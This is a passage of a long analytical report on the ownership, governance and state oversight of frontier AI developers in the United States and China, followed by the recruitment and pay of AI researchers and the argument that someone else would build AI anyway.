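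Meta's record is less clear. Zuckerberg spent heavily on virtual reality, and the company's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. A chief executive without a majority of the votes might well have lost his job that autumn. Zuckerberg stayed and cut costs, and by the end of 2025 the shares had risen more than fivefold. But $100 invested in Meta at the end of 2020 had grown to only $243 by then, including dividends, while the same sum invested in the companies Meta compares itself with had grown to $445.

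An investment of $100 in Alphabet grew to $361 over the same five years, while its comparison group reached only $138. The two companies chose different comparison groups, so these figures are not directly comparable. Even so, results under founder control have ranged from very good to rather poor.

*Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, examined American companies with two classes of shares. It found that a company tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger financial stake in it, and less when they had more of the votes. The statistical evidence was weaker after accounting for companies choosing their own share structures. The result makes sense if founders take more care with money that is largely their own. If Meta wasted $10 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $1.35 billion, while Musk would lose at least $4 billion if SpaceX did the same.

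In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake widened, chief executives received higher pay, acquisitions destroyed value more often, and capital spending added less to the value of the company. The finding on capital spending is a warning for shareholders in companies whose founders are spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, though neither study covers a period when AI required such sums.

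These results seem to conflict with Ritter's finding that technology companies with unequal votes did unusually well in the three years after listing. Age may explain much of the difference. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that companies with unequal votes start out with higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but lose this advantage within roughly six to nine years. A founder's vision may be most valuable when a company is young and few outsiders understand it. The Council of Institutional Investors' seven-year limit fits this evidence fairly well. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so both are well past that limit.

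All of this research measures what shareholders gain, and a company can make its shareholders rich while harming everyone else. For the public, the better argument for founder control is that it makes one person clearly responsible. Bovens's problem of many hands hardly arises at SpaceX, where everyone knows who could have stopped a dangerous release. A founder who cannot be dismissed can also delay a profitable model even if investors object. Musk has had that power at xAI since 2023. He could have paused its training for six months at any time, as the letter he signed asked of every laboratory, but he chose to build faster.

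Knowing who is responsible is useful only if someone can act on it. Shareholders cannot remove Musk or Zuckerberg, and regulators and courts mostly act after the damage is done. The arguments about a founder's vision and long horizons also don't carry over to whoever owns the shares next. SpaceX's Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to members of the holder's family, so Musk's heirs could inherit control of an AI laboratory even if they have never built a company.

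## Chinese developers: private founders under state supervision

Liang Wenfeng owns 67.4% of DeepSeek, the company he founded, which is a larger share than Musk has of SpaceX or Zuckerberg has of Meta. Other shareholders cannot dismiss him, but the Chinese government might be able to push him out. It decides which companies may list their shares and who may leave the country. Jack Ma, once China's best-known founder, lost control of one of his companies after regulators took action against it.

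DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Alibaba make most of the leading open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. OpenAI can withdraw a model by switching off access to it, but neither Liang nor the government can recall one that thousands of people have already copied, so any restraint has to work before release.

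### How a trading firm paid for DeepSeek

Liang was born in 1985 and studied engineering at Zhejiang University. In 2015 he and two classmates founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, according to Aaj Tak's *कौन हैं AI की दुनिया में तहलका मचाने वाले DeepSeek फाउंडर* (2026). High-Flyer used machine learning in its trading and invested in computing and AI research. In 2023 Liang turned its research unit into DeepSeek. The company took no outside money for three years, so it had no outside investors asking when it would make a profit.

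In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang described his researchers as mostly new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years into their careers. Such recruits have few habits to unlearn, and they probably have less standing to challenge a founder than the senior staff who left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, and that money had never been the problem. He has since told investors that he puts basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit and will keep releasing open models. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeated the commitment to AGI several times in May 2026. His conduct fits these statements fairly well, since he paid for the research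 long before it could earn anything. But Beijing also wants AGI developed in China, so a founder who cared mainly about official support could say the same things.

### Outside money, mostly without votes

DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round in June 2026. Liang, who had held nearly 90% of the company, contributed the most, around $3 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reported that these investors got no votes and cannot sell for five years.

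China's national AI investment fund got better terms. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the fund bought shares directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, but notes that Reuters could not verify these details. The fund invested only about $150 million, or 0.3% of the company at a $50 billion valuation, though under earlier plans it might have led the round. Its stake carries little voting power, but it may help officials learn more about what the company is doing, and Liang would find it awkward to ignore them.

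The second round, in autumn 2026, was twice as large. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* reported that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from almost 30 investors, with 27% coming from state capital. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that the partnership holding the new investors' shares owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. State investors therefore gained a little under 5% of the company in this round. China Mobile, China Telecom and an arm of the brokerage Citic Securities took part, and The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* also lists the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT as investors. Because DeepSeek has difficulty buying American chips, a chipmaker may have more influence as a supplier than as a shareholder.

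Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%. Dilution of 17.3% alone would have reduced it to 67.5%, so he seems to have sold almost nothing. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles, increase its capital or merge it. If votes are proportional to stakes, Liang can still do all of these alone, by a margin of less than one percentage point. The shares in the partnership he manages would probably add to that margin.

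### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019. Several local government funds backed it, which helped it win contracts from state-owned companies, according to The Straits Times' *China's OpenAI rival Zhipu rises after $715 million IPO*. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and now trades as Z.AI. It has no shares with extra votes, but its founders and their holding companies agreed to vote together, which gave them about 30% of the votes after the listing. The other shareholders could still outvote them if they united.

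Estimates of the wealth of Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, differ widely. Forbes put his fortune at $28.4 billion in July, in an article carried by Formosa Deportiva, *El multimillonario chino de la IA, Yan Junjie* (2026). The Hurun rich list put it at $5.9 billion in October, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng debuts in 7th place on Hurun China Rich List* (2026). The share price fell between the two estimates, but sources also disagree about which shares to count. etnet's *Company Information* records Liu's interest at the listing as 20.82% of the company, while Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited* lists it as 0.21%.

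Most of the gap is probably stock that Liu votes on behalf of others. Simply Wall St also lists a staff share scheme that holds 15% of the company. At HK$379.20, the closing price on 1 December in *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), the larger holding would be worth about $4.5 billion and the smaller one about $45 million, so a rich list that counts every share a person votes as their own can overstate their wealth a hundredfold.

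Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in 2021 after more than six years at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, according to Al Bayan's *عمره 36 عاماً.. كيف صنع شاب صيني ثروة بمليارات الدولارات؟*. MiniMax's early backers were mostly private. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* reports that before the listing, Alibaba held 13.7% of the company, the games company miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%. It calls these companies controlling shareholders, but MiniMax's own filing uses that term for a group of holding companies tied to Yan.

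Taibo (2026) reported that one of those companies, Alpha EXP, had 19.96% of the shares but 59.98% of the votes in June 2026, because its shares carry ten votes each. Hong Kong's listing rules limit this power more than SpaceX's bylaws limit Musk's. Each share carries only one vote when shareholders change the company's constitution or choose independent directors. The extra votes also end if the founder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares, so Yan's heirs could not inherit his control.

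In July Yan told his staff that he would take no salary until MiniMax achieves AGI. He also promised employees shares equal to 4% of the company over four years, according to The Standard's *MiniMax’s CEO forgoes salary until AGI as shares dive 16 percent*. Those shares equal about a fifth of Alpha EXP's holding. If they came from that holding and lost their extra votes, Alpha EXP would still have about 54% of the votes, based on the June share counts.

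Yan's fortune fell from $12.6 billion in March to $959.5 million by November, according to Forbes figures in AzerNEWS's *China's MiniMax founder loses over 90% of fortune as AI competition intensifies*. He could not have sold shares at the peak, because Hong Kong bars controlling shareholders from selling in the first six months after a listing. Competition explains much of the fall. Kommersant's *Основатель MiniMax потерял $11,6 млрд и перестал быть миллиардером* (2026) reported that MiniMax lost $358 million in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $116.6 million.

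### Fortunes in China and the United States

The table shows recent estimates for founders whose wealth comes mainly from an AI developer. The figures for Liang, Brockman and Amodei are from The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The figure for Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, is his shareholding, as listed by Simply Wall St, multiplied by the share price on 1 December.

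| Founder | Company | Estimated wealth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | $55 billion | November 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI | $25.5 billion | November 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $22 billion | November 2026 |
| Tang Jie | Zhipu | $1.3 billion (Zhipu shares only) | 1 December 2026 |
| Yan Junjie | MiniMax | $0.96 billion | November 2026 |

Liang is the richest person in this group even though investors value DeepSeek at less than a tenth of what Anthropic was worth at its listing. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026) attributes this to how much of the company he kept. High-Flyer's money let him put off selling shares until DeepSeek was famous, whereas Anthropic's seven founders needed investors from the start and divided the remaining shares among themselves. The stock those seven kept was worth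 about $140 billion in total at the offer price, far more than Liang has.

Liang's title of richest AI creator also depends on a narrow definition. It leaves out Musk, Zuckerberg and Brin, whose fortunes are each several times the size of his. In China it leaves out Zhang Yiming, whose fortune Hurun put at $99.7 billion. Zhang founded ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains its own large models. Liang's $55 billion is also a paper value for shares that are not yet publicly traded. DeepSeek may list in 2027, and the value of his shares could then fall quickly, as MiniMax's shareholders have seen.

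### What the state can do

The state's best-documented power over developers is registration. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register its algorithms and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values". In October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration that covers open-source releases and overseas use, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Officials therefore have a chance to object before a company releases a model abroad. Outsiders cannot see what officials check or whether they have ever refused a registration.

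That registration came as China was tightening its export rules. The commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, so the controls would matter more to a founder who wanted to move the company's unpublished research abroad.

Listings give the state another hold over founders. Zhipu wants to sell shares in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong. The company, then called Knowledge Atlas Technology, told shareholders that it needed approval from China's securities regulator and the Shanghai exchange. The state can also make founders richer. Plans to ease listing rules for AI companies helped drive up their shares in June, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026).

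A small shareholding can carry a lot of influence if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek could work similarly, but DeepSeek has not published the terms.

Chinese company law also requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work. Companies this large almost certainly have them, but there is no good public evidence on whether a Party branch influences which models DeepSeek trains.

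The evidence for travel limits comes from unnamed people quoted in the press. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. If both reports are right, a DeepSeek researcher who objects to the company's work could go to fewer other employers than one at OpenAI, and a threat of mass resignation like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI would be much weaker at DeepSeek.

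Officials have reportedly also tried to influence technical choices. Beijing has encouraged companies to use Chinese chips, according to Japan Today's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after trying, with official encouragement, to train it on Huawei's chips. This pressure serves national self-sufficiency, and any effect on safety is accidental.

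### The lesson of Ant Group

Jack Ma co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant was about to raise about $34 billion in what would have been the largest listing in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. By January 2023 Ant had announced a restructuring that cut Ma's voting power from more than half to about 6%.

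Ant's lending was also at issue. The company arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. A regulator in any country might have objected to that. But the regulators had known about Ant's lending for years and acted within days of Ma's criticism, so founders could reasonably conclude that his speech determined at least the timing.

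Ma is still very rich, and in February 2025 he and Liang attended a meeting that Xi Jinping held with entrepreneurs. Alibaba, under its chairman Joe Tsai and chief executive Eddie Wu, has become a leading developer of open-weight models and an investor in both Zhipu and MiniMax. A founder who has watched this would expect the state to tolerate great wealth, but would think hard before criticising a regulator in public.

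### Accountable to the state

Chinese officials can question a founder, judge the answers and impose severe consequences, so they meet Bovens's definition of a forum. Liang's 67.4% majority would protect him from these officials no better than Ma's majority protected Ma. In this respect, the Chinese founders are more accountable than Musk, whom only courts and regulators with limited powers can restrain.

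State supervision doesn't make the developers accountable to the public. Chinese citizens cannot vote the regulators out, and the courts and the press answer to the Party. The public benefits when its interests happen to match the government's, as they may have over Ant's loans. Their interests diverge over political speech. For example, DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This protects the Party but denies information to users who want to know what happened, and those users have nowhere to complain.

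The state also has conflicting interests. It regulates these companies while owning shares in them, buying their products and promoting them. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrated Zhipu's listing as proof that the city leads the global race in large models. If a Zhipu model turned out to be dangerous, officials would have the power to stop it, but doing so would mean giving up some of that success. We can only guess how they would choose, because the Ant case concerned finance and gives little indication of how they weigh the risks of AI.

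Fear of the regulator may even make those risks harder to judge. Altman and Amodei argue in public about whether the industry should slow down, and outsiders can compare what they say with what they do. Liang has given only a few interviews, so hardly anyone outside DeepSeek knows whether he thinks AGI could be dangerous, or what he would do if he decided it was.

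## Researchers and engineers: how they are hired and paid

DeepSeek mostly hires new graduates and people early in their careers, while Anthropic hires almost none. OpenAI's employees receive more stock on average than those of any previous large technology start-up. A few thousand researchers and engineers at the American companies have become rich without founding or running one.

### The way in

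Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* summarises an analysis of 1,680 LinkedIn profiles of Anthropic engineers. The median engineer had 12.2 years of earlier experience, and only 50 had fewer than three years. Google was by far the largest source of hires, while OpenAI and DeepMind together supplied about 94. Only 13.7% held a doctorate. Many had built databases, security systems or large networks of servers, which makes sense for a company that has to keep huge numbers of chips running. The analysis relies on self-reported information and may miss researchers who don't call themselves engineers and are more likely to have doctorates.

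Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon educated about a quarter of these engineers. The same four universities top the list of where OpenAI's staff studied in Briefly's *New ranking*. Yet few of OpenAI's job advertisements require a degree, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Dropping this requirement does little to broaden hiring if most applicants with the right experience come from the same few places.

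Many people also move with colleagues, in a field that *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls "deeply insular". Mira Murati took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her to Thinking Machines Lab, the company she founded in February 2025, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues from his protein-folding team soon followed.

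*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. AI specialists increasingly went to a small set of leading firms, but the firms at the centre of the network changed more often than in other kinds of work. So a new company can break into the leading group, as Anthropic did, though it may have to hire from companies already in it.

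The usual first step, a job at a large technology company, is becoming harder to get. Twelve such companies, including Google and Meta, hired about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), which draws on the venture capital firm's own database. If Anthropic keeps recruiting people with a decade of experience at these companies, it will eventually have fewer to choose from. Among the 172 Anthropic engineers with less than six years' experience, half had interned at companies such as Google and Meta or at leading trading firms. Ten (about 6%) had come through fellowships in AI safety research.

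### Safety fellowships

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Its mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so a fellow can spend three months working with a possible future employer. About 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

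In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. The programme seems to help at least partly by vouching for people. Only 123 alumni replied, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. The survey also counts most respondents as working for both a safety organisation and a frontier laboratory. They may do safety work inside a laboratory, or the categories may be faulty, so the survey is poor evidence of how many alumni the frontier laboratories hire.

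Some MATS alumni work on making models more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* cites two who described their job as pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside safety research. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and gains much of its ability.

### Who stays and who moves

The table combines data from SignalFire and Zeki Data. SignalFire measured how many of the people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. Fortune (2025) and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported its findings. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported its figures.

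| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Zeki's ratio of hires to departures is higher for companies that are growing fast, even if their staff are just as likely to leave. A company of 1,000 people that loses 100 has a ratio of 10 to 1 if it hires 1,000, but 2 to 1 if it hires 200. SignalFire's figures avoid this problem, but they describe people who joined when Anthropic was tiny. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is also too small to mean much.

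Meta did worse in a third dataset, from People in AI, which Huxiu cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026). The company hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 in the year to August 2026. People in AI relies on LinkedIn profiles and keyword searches, and covers a later period and a narrower group than Zeki. Both datasets could be right if many of the people Meta hired in 2025 left in 2026.

### What the companies pay

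OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, the Wall Street Journal reported from documents OpenAI had shown investors. After inflation, that is about seven times what Google awarded per employee in 2003, the year before it went public, and 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies before they went public, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. The awards, about $6 billion in total, were expected to equal 46% of OpenAI's revenue, against about 6% at a typical company before it goes public. The 46% figure is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion.

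OpenAI's British subsidiary, which has to file accounts, had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £87.4 million on wages, £167.8 million on share awards and about £2.8 million on pensions and other benefits, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). That is about £2.3 million per person, almost 60 times the median full-time salary in Britain. Wages alone averaged nearly £800,000, which may include one-off bonuses. The £167.8 million is the cost OpenAI recorded for the shares, and nobody received it in cash, according to Dagens PS' *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*.

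Anthropic's 43 British staff cost about £560,000 each in 2024, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. That was much less than OpenAI's British average that year of about $1.47 million, or roughly £1.1 million, based on Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Anthropic's older stock awards are now worth far more than they were then.

Anthropic's outstanding stock options carried paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September 2026, according to its listing documents, as reported in The Business Times article *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of this was on vested options, which holders had worked long enough to use. Holders must pay an average of $2.91 a share, and Anthropic seems to have valued the shares at about $70 to calculate the $119 billion. At the $83 offer price, the roughly 1.77 billion options outstanding at the listing carried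 gains of about $142 billion.

Outside estimates go beyond what the filing discloses. Anthropic employees' options and other stock were worth about $232 billion at the offer price, or an average of $44 million each, according to a CNBC calculation in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, and Sacra, a research firm, used models to estimate how many people became millionaires.

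| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average stock award, 2025 | About $1.5 million | Company documents for investors, reported by the press |
| OpenAI UK's average pay and stock, 2025 | About £2.3 million | Filed accounts, divided by headcount |
| Gains on Anthropic options, 30 September 2026 | $119 billion, about $73 billion of it vested | Company filing |
| Anthropic employees' equity at $83 a share | About $232 billion | CNBC's calculation from filed share counts |
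| Anthropic staff with equity above $1 million | About 5,100 | Hill's model |
| Current and former Anthropic staff with at least $1 million vested | About 2,800 | Sacra's model |

Hill's and Sacra's numbers differ partly because Sacra counted only vested equity. Neither firm could see individual holdings.

A recruiter quoted by Huxiu claimed that the most sought-after new doctoral graduates in China get 8 to 9 million yuan a year, somewhat over $1 million. The companies have not confirmed this.

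### Why the average misleads

Most people in OpenAI's London office may have received far less than the average of £2.3 million. If ten researchers got £15 million each and the other 100 staff got £1.08 million each, the total would still be £258 million, but those 100 would have received less than half the average. The real split is unknown, though the office includes sales and government affairs staff, who probably earn far less than its best-known researchers.

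Anthropic's equity is also very unevenly spread, if Hill's estimates are right. About 2,800 of the company's 5,300 employees would hold more than $10 million, and about 600 would hold more than $100 million. The median employee would have a little over $10 million, less than a quarter of the $44 million average.

The main reason is when people joined. At $1.30 a share, the average exercise price of options granted in 2024, $100,000 buys about 77,000 shares, for a gain of $6.3 million at the offer price. At $58.90, the price investors paid in May 2026, it buys about 1,700 shares, for a gain of $41,000. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, told CNN that being early matters more than being senior, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Whoever got an assistant's job that Anthropic advertised in May 2024 may now be richer than a distinguished scientist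 who joined in 2026. The job was to manage executives' calendars and expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity.

### Turning stock into money

Many companies make new employees wait before the first instalment of their equity vests. OpenAI dropped its six-month wait around the end of 2025, which made it safer to join. People who leave still forfeit any equity that has not yet vested.

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in a sale arranged by the company, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Huxiu. Those 75 received about a third of the money. Anthropic set stricter limits in its 2025 buyback, which let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares for no more than $2 million, The Decoder reported in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires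 this month*.

In April 2026, Anthropic employees and other holders sold another 180 million shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If they had waited seven months, those shares would have been worth about $10 billion more at the offer price. Colleagues who saw this may be slower to sell next time.

After a company lists its shares, employees usually cannot sell theirs for three to six months, a period called the lock-up. Anthropic let eligible employees sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and will let them sell up to another 35% after it publishes its 2026 results. An engineer with $10 million of stock could sell $1 million at once, but if the price then fell by 10%, the remaining $9 million would lose $900,000, probably more than two years' salary. A decision to hold back a dangerous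 model could easily lower the price that much, so employees who argue for one may be arguing against their own financial interest.

### Meta's offers

Meta's recruitment drive in summer 2025 pushed pay up sharply. Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI's staff bonuses of $100 million, and that nobody had accepted so far. Anthropic's Ben Mann confirmed that the offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. The Journal later reported packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a nine-figure package of stock spread over several years is very different from a $100 million cheque on the first day.

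Such sums can make business sense. For example, if a company spent $2 billion training a model, a researcher who cut that cost by 5% would save it $100 million. Huxiu argues that companies also price in what a rival would lose, so part of the pay reflects the race between them and could disappear if the race slowed.

More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses in August, a few worth millions, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, as OODA Loop noted in *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*.

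Meta also pursued people whose companies it could not buy. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta after Safe Superintelligence rejected Meta's bid. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had turned down a package from Meta that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch had joined Meta by October.

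Headlines exaggerated some of the departures that followed. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that two researchers who had supposedly quit Meta's elite group had never started work there. But if the People in AI figures are roughly right, Meta had no more research scientists a year later, despite its spending.

### What a refusal shows

Anthropic employees' refusals of Meta's offers in the summer of 2025 are weak evidence that researchers care about more than money, because refusing turned out to be very profitable. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At the offer price in November 2026, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting options and other promised shares, or roughly 24 times as much. Even after dilution, someone who turned Meta down and kept their Anthropic stock probably saw its value grow more than tenfold. They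 could not have known this in advance, but they may well have expected a large gain.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that they or their colleagues left partly for cash and for stock in companies about to go public. They also described low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, and people who had joined to do open-ended science ended up building products. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. That August, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman.

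Money did not keep Noam Shazeer either. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back from Character.AI, his start-up, and in June 2026 he left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Once people are this rich, another fortune may matter less to them than what they get to work on. (Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, so any options its remaining staff held are probably worth little.)

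The best evidence of motives other than money comes from people who give it up and own no stock in a rival company. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) describes academics who made that choice. Much of the data suggests that such people are becoming rarer.

### Universities, governments and non-profits

Researchers from the University of Chicago, the US Census Bureau and elsewhere followed the careers of 42,000 American AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by linking their publications to government employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the income of the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, at 2015 prices, according to Segye Ilbo's *연구실서 빅테크로*. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so the pay gap is probably wider now.

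Researchers who left universities for companies earned 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. They also published 65% fewer papers a year and filed 530% more patents. About 70% were still in industry five years later, as ifeng reported in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

Pay is only part of the attraction, because AI companies offer far more computing power than universities can. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports that The Atlantic counted more than 80 current or former professors at four companies, probably an undercount, and that some universities have cancelled courses for lack of teachers.

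Governments need some of the same people to test models and write rules. Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, advertised research posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000. OpenAI's wages in London averaged more than five times that, excluding stock. The pay scale for most American federal professionals had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, although some agencies can pay more. OpenAI offered $555,000 plus equity for the job of head of preparedness, which involves assessing the dangers of its models.

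Starting pay is even lower in the non-profit sector. MATS pays fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks and covers housing and meals. An OpenAI software intern on the advertised $60 an hour would earn almost twice as much over the same period.

The companies are also hiring the economists and philosophers who might otherwise assess them from outside. Over about three months in 2026, Google and Anthropic recruited three leading economists who study AI's effect on jobs, as Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*. Those economists may learn things inside that no outsider could, but governments now have fewer experts outside the AI companies to ask how many jobs AI will destroy.

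Some researchers and engineers may return to universities and share what they learned, and those who have sold their stock can afford to work for a regulator or a charity. Anyone who takes such a job while still holding stock will have a financial interest in the company they are judging. Anthropic's matching of staff donations could pay for a lot of outside research, though a charity that depends on Anthropic stock might hesitate to publish something that would lower the stock's price.

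## Join, stay or leave: the argument that someone else would build it

Most people who build frontier AI and also fear it say they carry on because someone less careful would build it if they stopped. People who make this replacement argument usually have a particular rival in mind. Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could be more careful. Musk started xAI after deciding that a general pause was unrealistic. American companies as a group point to China, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

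The strongest version of the argument starts from the fact that several groups can build equally powerful systems at about the same time. If the careful groups decline, the careless ones will build them anyway. A careful group that builds can also study the most capable models and show competitors that caution is practical. Anthropic made this argument in a June 2026 blog post, writing that slowing down would be good but that everyone could be less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, criticised the argument as circular.

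Employees make the same argument about a single job. They say the company will fill the vacancy, probably with someone who worries less. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel that if their companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

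Both versions of the argument rest on four claims: the technology would arrive anyway, this builder is more careful than whoever would take its place, being at the frontier brings influence, and joining the race does not speed it up much.

### Would the technology arrive anyway?

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would probably match its best models within months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

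The gaps used to be larger. Few companies took AGI seriously when Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders later worried mainly about one competitor. The claim that someone else would build frontier AI has become truer partly because people acted on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each entered partly to stop someone else from winning, and now any of them could take another's place.

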